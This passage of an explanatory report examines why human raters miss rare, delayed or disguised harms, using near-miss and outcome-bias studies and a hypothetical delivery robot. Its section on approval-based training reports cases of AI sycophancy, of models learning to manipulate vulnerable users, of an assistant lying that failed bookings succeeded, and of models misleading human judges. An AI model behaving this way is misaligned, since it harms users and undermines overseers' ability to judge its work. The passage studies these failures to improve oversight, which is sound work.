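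Raters are much more likely to see near misses than crashes. Suppose the robot squeezes past somebody in 20 of every 1,000 deliveries, and one of those 20 close passes ends in a crash, which matches its usual crash rate. A rater who watches 20 deliveries then has a 2% chance of seeing a crash but a 32% chance of seeing at least one near miss. The near miss also shows which behaviour causes the crashes. At these rates, each close pass loses about 500 points on average, a twentieth of the points lost in a crash.

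A careful rater should become more worried after seeing a near miss. Suppose a rater's past experience amounts to one close pass in 100 deliveries and one crash in 20 close passes, which implies a crash rate of 1 in 2,000. The rater then watches a robot make 20 deliveries, including one close pass that ends safely. The tallies become two close passes in 120 deliveries and one crash in 21 close passes, so the estimated crash rate rises to about 1 in 1,260. After 20 uneventful deliveries, it would have fallen to 1 in 2,400. The safe ending lowers the estimate slightly, but the close pass itself raises it much more.

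### Close calls that pass for good management

People often count a lucky escape as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings to the managers with successes and near misses, and rated both significantly higher than the managers whose missions failed.

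Further experiments tested what people do after learning about near misses. In one computer task, participants planned a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on past failures, but one group's briefing included an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

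This might be reasonable, because if a vehicle has come through danger several times, perhaps the danger was smaller than people thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. They distinguish perceived risk, which is how dangerous a situation feels, from calculated statistical risk. They suspect that people form the feeling from associations with past events and calculate the statistical risk by applying rules.

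If they are right, a rater could know that one close pass in 20 ends in a crash and still feel comfortable watching one that didn't. Raters who answer within a few seconds, as they did in the early preference experiments, probably rely more on that feeling than on the odds.

How concretely people think about a near miss also seems to affect how they judge it. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, ran four studies comparing concrete thinking with abstract thinking. People prompted to think concretely rated a manager responsible for a near miss more favourably than people prompted to think abstractly. Kirshner argues that concrete thinking makes people focus on the case in front of them and neglect how often such cases go wrong. Raters may be especially prone to this because a video clip is very concrete evidence.

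### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a past near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared among people with different levels of expertise.

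In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged in a near miss, people tend to conclude that they or their surroundings can withstand the hazard. If the story includes visible harm, or draws attention to how the event almost caused harm, people feel vulnerable. Dillon thinks the near miss changes how bad people expect the consequences to be, rather than how likely they think the event is.

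In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who learned of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who were told nothing or people who learned of a near miss with obvious bad effects. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which partly explained their choices, but it did not change their appetite for risk.

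Experts may make this mistake too. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a study in which both the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less hurricane insurance after a near miss, and some chose none.

Evidence from real hazards is more mixed. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents thought the risk was lower after a fire narrowly missed them, but said they planned to take more precautions. Dillon also cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many residents had evacuated. The false alarm had only a minor influence on their decisions about the next hurricane. Unlike raters, who only watch a recording and have nothing at stake, these people had lived through the event and had homes to protect.

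When a delivery robot passes a pedestrian, an early arrival and no injury are signs that all is well. If the pedestrian stumbled or dropped a bag, the rater might see the same pass as a near miss. The votes could then depend on how the pedestrian reacted, even if the robot had driven the same way.

### Judging decisions by their results

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

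The students saw seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result. They rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey had instructed the students to judge the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. Afterwards, they asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group they still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

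It can be reasonable to take the outcome into account. Baron and Hershey point out that it can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, which is why they told the students the exact odds. Raters seldom know the odds of a crash, so a safe ending gives them some evidence that the robot drove safely, but the evidence is very weak. Suppose that a pass has either a 5% or a 0.01% chance of ending in a crash. A safe ending is only about 1.05 times as likely with the safer pass as with the more dangerous one, while a crash is 500 times as likely with the more dangerous one. Raters should therefore give a safe ending almost no weight, although they are right to give a crash a lot.

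Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments resembles the situation of a rater with two clips. Forty people used a scale from −30 to 30 to judge choices between gambles. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He would learn the gamble's outcome even if he took the $200.

| The man's choice | Average rating if the gamble won | Average rating if the gamble lost |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
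| Took the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The cautious choice led by 21.6 points when the gamble lost but by only 1.8 when it won. The gamble was worth $240 on average, more than the $200 the cautious man took, so taking it was not foolish. But he got less credit for taking the $200 when the gamble would have won. A rater who watches one robot wait while another gets through safely may likewise mark down the waiting robot for wasting time.

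The original experiments were small, but a much larger one also found outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was larger when a doctor had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90).

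Aiyer and colleagues also asked people whether the outcome should count. Most thought it should, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said it should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A developer who wants raters to ignore outcomes may therefore have to persuade them that they should, as well as get them to do it.

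Neither experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. If success raises ratings, a robot that gets lucky in a near miss receives credit it doesn't deserve. If only failure changes them, the lucky robot gets roughly the rating it would have received from people who didn't know the result, and the main problem is that raters don't realise how risky the decision was.

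### Driving videos with and without the close call

*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) came closer to measuring what a close call adds. The researchers collected videos that drivers had posted online of cars steering themselves, and focused on "micro accidents" such as braking sharply just short of an obstacle, weaving across a lane or running a red light.

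The researchers made two versions of each of 40 videos, one that stopped 0.4 seconds before the micro accident, about how long a driver needs to perceive a risk, and one that continued through it. Each participant, a licensed driver, watched one video of around 30 seconds and rated the situation's risk from 1 to 7. After removing invalid answers, the researchers had 189 surveys for the shortened videos and 232 for the full ones.

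The average risk rating was 4.01 for the shortened videos and 4.61 for the full ones, a statistically significant difference, so people did not simply treat the micro accident as proof that all was well. But the increase was only a tenth of the scale's range, even though some of the videos showed near-collisions. The study had no videos of ordinary driving for comparison, and a micro accident is a visible error, unlike a smooth pass that is too close. Participants also rated risk rather than choosing the better drive, so a rater could give a clip 4.61 for risk and still prefer it because the car arrived sooner.

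Xiang and colleagues asked people who saw the shortened videos how likely an emergency was and how dangerous it would be. Their overall risk ratings followed expected danger (coefficient 0.770) more closely than likelihood (0.299). "Dangerous" and "risky" mean almost the same in everyday speech, which may explain part of the difference, but the result fits Dillon's view that near misses affect judgments of risk mainly through the consequences people imagine.

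This could help with the smooth robot, whose crashes are rare but terrible. A rater who imagines a serious injury might vote against a close pass even if they think a crash is unlikely. If they imagine only a harmless bump, they may see little wrong with the pass, even if the bump seems quite likely.

Fewer than a third of those who saw the shortened videos expected an emergency, so many raters may not recognise a near miss. Signs of trouble on screen seemed to help. When the car's display showed that it had misread the lane markings, people rated an emergency as more likely (4.78, compared with 3.94 when the display looked normal). In the full videos, they rated the situation as slightly riskier when the human driver had stepped in (4.65 against 4.47). An intervention shows that somebody thought the car needed help, and raters don't have that clue when a delivery robot gets through on its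 own.

### What the votes reward

Suppose raters compare two clips from the same street. One robot brushes past a pedestrian and arrives early, while the other waits. If raters treat the close pass as an ordinary success, 80% choose it and it scores 1.39 above waiting, the same as an uneventful delivery. If they all see it as a near-accident, 95% choose waiting and the close pass scores 2.94 below it, the same as a crash.

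Real raters would probably disagree about it. If a fraction q of them see an accident that almost happened and the rest see a success, then

share of votes for the close pass = 0.80 − 0.75q

The votes split evenly when q, the share of raters who recognise the danger, is 40%. If fewer recognise it, the comparison rewards the robot for taking the risk.

Including the passes that end in crashes wouldn't change this if raters judged by outcomes. Nineteen in 20 close passes end safely and win 80% of their comparisons with waiting, while the one that ends in a crash wins 5%. Overall, close passes win 76% of comparisons and score 1.17 above waiting, so training would push the policy to make more of them. If the robot went from 20 close passes in 1,000 deliveries to 200, with the same chance of a crash each time, it would crash once in 100 deliveries. Its average value would fall from 2 points per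 delivery to about −88.

Votes against near misses would help much more than votes against the rare crash. As with judgements of regret, the penalty applies every time the robot makes the dangerous choice, so even a small penalty can teach it to wait. Raters would also see 20 near misses for every crash, which gives the reward model far more examples to learn from, provided it can tell a near miss from a safe pass.

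The benefit mostly disappears when developers use the votes to rank finished robots. Even if raters reject the smooth robot in all 20 deliveries with a close pass, it wins 78.5% of comparisons.

### Can raters ignore the outcome?

Telling raters to judge the decision and ignore how it turned out may not be enough to remove the bias. Baron and Hershey gave their students almost exactly this instruction, and the bias remained. The instruction may have reduced it, but they had no group without the instruction for comparison. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to a decision maker's intentions beforehand reduced the bias. That would be harder with a robot, which may have no intentions that a rater can check.

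What leaders emphasise may also affect how people judge near misses. Design World reports on a study of problems during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. When NASA's leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project, the organisation was more likely to recognise near misses instead of passing them off as successes. But other things may have changed at NASA at the same times, and its engineers had far longer to examine each problem than a rater has to judge a clip.

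The closest test with recorded behaviour is the small delivery van experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in which a question about decision-making made no significant difference. The experiment does not show whether people who rate AI systems could follow such an instruction when a dangerous choice has turned out well.

An experiment could settle this by showing some raters a clip of a close pass that stops just before the outcome is clear, and showing others the same pass with a safe ending. Half of each group would get the instruction to judge only the decision. If the safe ending increases the robot's share of votes only among raters without the instruction, the instruction works. If most raters choose the close pass in both versions, with or without the instruction, they have not recognised the danger, and telling them to ignore the outcome will not help.

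## Has training on human approval produced rare harms that raters missed?

The delivery robots are imaginary, and most of the experiments described so far tested people's judgement rather than AI systems trained on it. There is less evidence from actual training, but in several cases, training on approval, or on an imitation of it, has produced harm that the people or models giving the approval didn't penalise. They can miss harm because it is rare and never appears in their sample, because it is delayed until after they vote, or because it is disguised as good work. Only rare harm is tail risk in the strict sense. The distinction matters because a larger sample will eventually expose a rare crash but won't help raters recognise a convincing lie.

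### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI gives its own account of the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included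 no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

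The flattery wasn't rare, since users in the test had presumably seen plenty of it and people complained within days of the full release. Approval ratings didn't reveal this part of the harm because flattery is pleasant to receive.

The worst harm was much rarer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. An update that lasted a few days can't have caused all these cases. The version that replaced it was also sycophantic, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. Some of the crises developed over weeks or months of use, so the harm was delayed as well as rare.

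An A/B test would have had trouble detecting harm like this. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. If all seven switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points, about as much as the smooth robot's crashes reduce its share of the votes.

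After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. These changes should help catch disguised harm that an experienced tester can sense in an ordinary conversation, but they would help less with a crisis that affects one user in thousands after weeks of use.

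To find rare harms that raters missed, a company has to search its records. When the crises began, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company has since started looking for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should respond. The company uses these guides to train the model and to track its performance before and after release.

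### Rare conversations that users rate highly

The best field evidence on rare harm and approval comes from another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In severe cases of "reality distortion potential", Claude confirmed a delusion, such as a belief in a government plot against the user, or supplied made-up information.

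Such cases made up 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), close to the smooth robot's crash rate. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually come to believe something false.

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values. In many of these conversations, users expressed regret, for example about sending a message that Claude had written for them.

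These harms were therefore rare, and often disguised or delayed. People who see the smooth robot crash at least vote against it, whereas many of the people Claude misled gave it a thumbs up. Collecting more of their votes would make the problem worse. The evidence is limited because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

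Raw user ratings are only one input to training, so the team also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected answers were harmful about as often as answers picked at random. Unlike the users, who seemed to favour harmful answers, the reward model showed no preference for them, but it didn't reliably penalise them either.

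### A model that learns whom to manipulate

Field data can't show whether the ratings caused the behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on approval from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios. In each round, the model talked to these users, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, and trained on those ratings.

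In one set of scenarios, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as using drugs again. Users the researchers call "gameable" approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others approved of sensible advice. The chatbot could tell the two groups apart by background information, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

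Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers report that the exact wording of the background information made no difference, and that the effect persisted when this information didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

This shows that rarity alone doesn't stop a model from learning a behaviour in training. The gameable users were recognisable and rewarded the same behaviour every time, so the model could adapt to 1 user in 50 without losing approval from the rest. A crash that follows 1 fast corner in 1,000, when that corner looks like all the others, provides a much weaker training signal.

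The training signal missed the harm because the victims approved of it. The harm was also hard to find in the finished model because gameable users were rare. If they make up 2% of users, a random sample of 20 conversations has a 67% chance of including none of them, although a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Standard tests did worse than random sampling, as the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The benchmark questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, in which case asking more of them wouldn't have helped.

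Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in one case it led to subtler manipulation. A travel-booking assistant had learned to hide technical errors by telling users that their bookings had succeeded. Users approved because they couldn't see the errors, and would have discovered the problem only later. With the filter in place, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them.

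The study's obvious weakness is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would reward harmful answers. The thumbs-up data from Claude suggest that some do, although real users may be harder for a model to identify. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are all far weaker than today's leading models.

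### Wrong answers that look right

The best-known study with human judges, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), is about disguised errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then paid people to check the models' work. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to run and test it.

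The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on visitors' votes on the public site Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests like those their raters tended to write. In all three cases, people approved of the trained model's work more often, but its correctness barely changed.

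| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before and after training | Share of wrong work that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions: judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs: two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of its faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote.

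None of this was rare. The models got about half of the two-option questions wrong, so raters saw failures constantly and didn't recognise them.

A later re-examination by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), cast doubt on how far the result applies to normal training. They report that the reward models for the question task were not given the passage, and that the model in training was given such a short extract that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. That model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have recognised a correct answer. Carroll also worked on the study of simulated users, so he doesn't doubt the general danger.

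The three researchers repeated the training run that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer lost accuracy as it gained reward. They didn't repeat the human ratings or the other two training runs, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

The original figures still show that people can become worse at judging a model's work after it has trained with a reward model that imitates their approval poorly. They are weak evidence that this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. Raters who compare uneventful clips lack that information, so the robot example is closer to the faulty set-up than to the corrected one.

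### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy for delayed harm is to delay the feedback too. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. A customer who wants an 8K television may give the chatbot a high rating for saying that one is available, then find out at home that this wasn't true. Training on the first rating rewards the chatbot for the false claim.

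In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer does after the conversation and how that turns out. The rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation. The chatbot can't get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic about the product, because the simulated outcome depends on the product's real features.

Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate feedback from an AI judge and another on the judge's feedback after the simulated outcome. They then tested the models with 200 people, who shopped for imaginary products that had to meet a given requirement. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

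| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two models received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led most people to decisions they regretted. This is good evidence that raters can miss harm that appears later, and that simulating the consequences can reveal it. But the harm was common, so nearly any simulated outcome would reveal it.

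A single simulated outcome gives a rater little information about the risk of a rare crash. If the simulator is accurate, 999 out of 1,000 simulated deliveries by the smooth robot end safely, so the rater will usually see a safe one and be as reassured as before. Showing the outcome could even strengthen outcome bias, because the rater would see a risky decision end well. The method would need to show raters many possible outcomes of the same decision, or the share that end in a crash.

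### How much is approval to blame?

Sycophancy doesn't always come from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Models that had learned from example answers but hadn't yet had preference training were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, where the average increase was 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when one model was trained on tasks with checkable answers and its score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

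Other evidence suggests that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users preferred sycophantic answers.

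These findings are compatible, because a model can first learn flattery from example answers and preference training may then fail to remove it if people prefer it. Yang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and those models' developers may make different choices from the largest companies. The study also does not rule out OpenAI's explanation for the GPT-4o update, which concerns the effect of adding a particular reward to an existing mixture. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the effect of the thumbs ratings alone is uncertain.

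All of these tests measure common behaviour, so a model could score the same before and after preference training while becoming much more dangerous to 1 user in 1,000.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained policies on real people's comparisons in a setting with a known rare catastrophe, then measured how often the catastrophe happens. Williams and colleagues studied harm to a small minority of users, but the users were simulated. Wen and colleagues used real human judgements, but the errors they studied were common. Sharma and colleagues measured rare harm among real users but couldn't control the training.

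The experiment would be fairly cheap to run in simulation. Suppose a robot makes one-minute deliveries and can save time by taking a corner fast. In four versions of the task, taking the corner fast causes a crash 1 time in 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. A crash does 20, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points of damage respectively, so the average loss is always 10 points per delivery. Raters learn how bad each kind of crash is, but not how often it happens. They compare two-second clips, ten-second clips or whole deliveries, which makes 12 conditions across the four versions.

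The experiment needs 42,000 comparisons if each condition has five training runs and each run uses 700 comparisons, as in the early work on simulated robots. Raters would spend roughly 560 hours watching them, compared with the 150 hours of human evaluation in the study by Wen and colleagues. After training, each policy would make 100,000 deliveries without raters watching, while software counted the crashes. In the rarest version, a policy that still took the fast corner every time would crash about 100 times, enough to estimate its crash rate reasonably well.

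By the earlier calculations, if raters judge whole deliveries only by their outcomes, with the same preferences and slips as before, the fitted reward penalises the fast corner only when it causes a crash more than about 32% of the time. Training should then remove the fast corner in the 1 in 2 version and keep it in the other three. If training also removes it at 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, raters must be voting against the risk itself, even in deliveries that end safely.

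A second set of policies would help locate the source of any failure. These would be trained on simulated raters who know the true odds and judge each decision by its expected outcome. If these policies avoid the fast corner while those trained on human votes keep taking it, the problem lies in what people notice or how they judge it. If both keep taking it, better raters won't be enough, and the developer has to change how training uses their votes.

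## Can near misses stand in for failures nobody has seen?

A developer can learn from near misses without asking a rater to judge them. The smooth delivery robot squeezes past a pedestrian in 20 of every 1,000 deliveries and crashes in one, so a log of 300 deliveries contains about six close passes and probably no crash. People tend to treat near misses as successes, but software can count them or measure how close each one came to a crash. If the developer knows how close passes relate to crashes, those six passes are evidence of how likely a crash is, even if none has happened yet. Safety engineers have looked for links between near misses and accidents in factories, in aviation and on roads, and researchers have begun to look for similar links in language models.

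### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

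The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, grew out of that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report things that went wrong or nearly did. Experienced analysts read the reports, call the sender if they need more detail, and remove anything that could identify the people involved. They alert whoever can fix an urgent hazard and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database. NASA runs the system because pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

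These reports are good for finding hazards that nobody had thought of, but they can't show how common a hazard is. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports about one runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that a recent article made pilots think about it. The promise of leniency also encourages people to report mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway. The database doesn't record how many flights passed without trouble. Calculating a rate requires a record of every flight, such as the flight recorder data that airlines search for landings that were too fast or too steep.

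### Heinrich's ratio

If the record of near misses is complete, the simplest way to forecast failures is to multiply the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known ratio in 1931. He wrote that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none.

The delivery robot has one crash for every 20 close passes. If a developer somehow knew this ratio and saw 20 close passes in 1,000 deliveries, they could estimate with 95% confidence that the crash rate was between about 0.6 and 1.5 per 1,000. Without the ratio, a developer who saw one crash in the same deliveries could only estimate a rate between about 0.03 and 5.6 per 1,000.

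Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the records behind them are missing. More importantly, they argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. A refinery can prevent slips and cuts without making an explosion less likely. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were safe.

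Heinrich was describing accidents of the same kind, but many people who later used his ratio dropped that condition and assumed that preventing any small accident would help to prevent large ones.

Even for one kind of accident, the ratio depends on what counts as a near miss. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* (Farah and Azevedo, 2017) cites an estimate of thousands of traffic conflicts for every crash, with the exact figure depending on how a conflict is defined. The ratio can also change when the system does. If a software update made the delivery robot slower to brake, the robot might make as many close passes as before but hit twice as many people.

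### Measuring how close it came

Road safety researchers can avoid assuming a ratio by measuring how close each near miss came to a crash, instead of only counting near misses. A common measure is *time to collision*, the number of seconds before two vehicles would touch if both kept their present course and speed. The researchers collect many small positive values and use them to estimate how often the time would reach zero, which means a crash.

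They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record. For a wide range of quantities, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow approximately the same family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution. If a near miss is any encounter closer than a threshold d, then

P(contact, given a near miss) = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

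The scale, σ, reflects how far near misses typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape, ξ, describes how quickly the more extreme ones become rare. If ξ is negative, the curve has an end point, and the forecast is zero if that point comes before contact. Multiplying the probability by the rate of near misses gives the forecast crash rate.

Suppose the delivery robot's software logs the smallest gap between the robot and a pedestrian, and that a close pass is any gap under 50 centimetres. The developer fits the curve to the close passes that ended safely and gets a scale of 22 centimetres and a shape of −0.2. The chance that a close pass reaches contact is

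(1 − 0.2 × 50/22)^5 = 0.545^5 = 0.048

From 20 close passes per 1,000 deliveries, the developer correctly forecasts about one crash per 1,000 without having recorded a crash.

The weak point is the shape of the distribution of gaps. The close passes in this example leave an average gap of about 32 centimetres, and the table keeps that average fixed while changing only the shape.

| Shape (ξ) | Chance that a close pass reaches contact | Forecast crashes per 1,000 deliveries |
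|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| −0.2 | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8% | 0.17 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth robot is the better choice if it crashes less than about 0.2 times per 1,000 deliveries, as it would in the last two rows. Twenty close passes aren't enough to rule out those rows with any confidence, because the standard error of the shape would be about 0.18. Reducing that error to about 0.02 would take 2,000 close passes, from 100,000 deliveries. The rule of three requires only 3,000 deliveries to rule out a crash rate of 1 in 1,000, so extreme value theory doesn't always reduce the amount of data needed. It reduces it most when crashes are much rarer than near misses.

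### Forecasts and real crashes

Forecasts of this kind have been fairly accurate on roads. Orsini, Gecchele and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale road safety evaluation using extreme value theory*, used a year of radar data from 19 points on an Italian motorway to measure the time to collision between successive vehicles. They compared the resulting forecasts of rear-end collisions with six years of crash records. At about 90% of the points, the recorded number of crashes fell within the forecast's 95% interval.

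Crash forecasts based on near misses depend heavily on the amount of data. For *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed traffic at junctions in Indiana for eight hours each and measured how soon one vehicle crossed a spot that another had just left. Their crash forecasts were promising but very uncertain. From simulations, they estimated that a few weeks of measurement would be about as informative as three years of crash counts. Those weeks also have to be representative. Orsini's team found in *Transferability and seasonality in extreme value theory applications to road safety* (2020) that forecasts from one short, continuous period could be far too high or too low because traffic changes with the seasons.

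Farah and Azevedo tested the method in a driving simulator, where they could count every crash. A hundred people overtook slower cars on two-lane roads 1,287 times and crashed head-on nine times. They removed the crashes and fitted an extreme value curve to the 463 overtakes that ended with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. From the curve, they estimated that 1.79% of such close calls would end in a crash. With the nine crashes included, the actual figure was 9 out of 472, or 1.91%.

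They got less consistent results from the threshold formula above. A threshold of 0.25 seconds gave an estimated crash rate of 0.63% of all overtakes, close to the true 0.70%, but a threshold of 1.5 seconds gave 0.05%. A developer who had seen no crashes would not have had the true rate to help choose between these thresholds.

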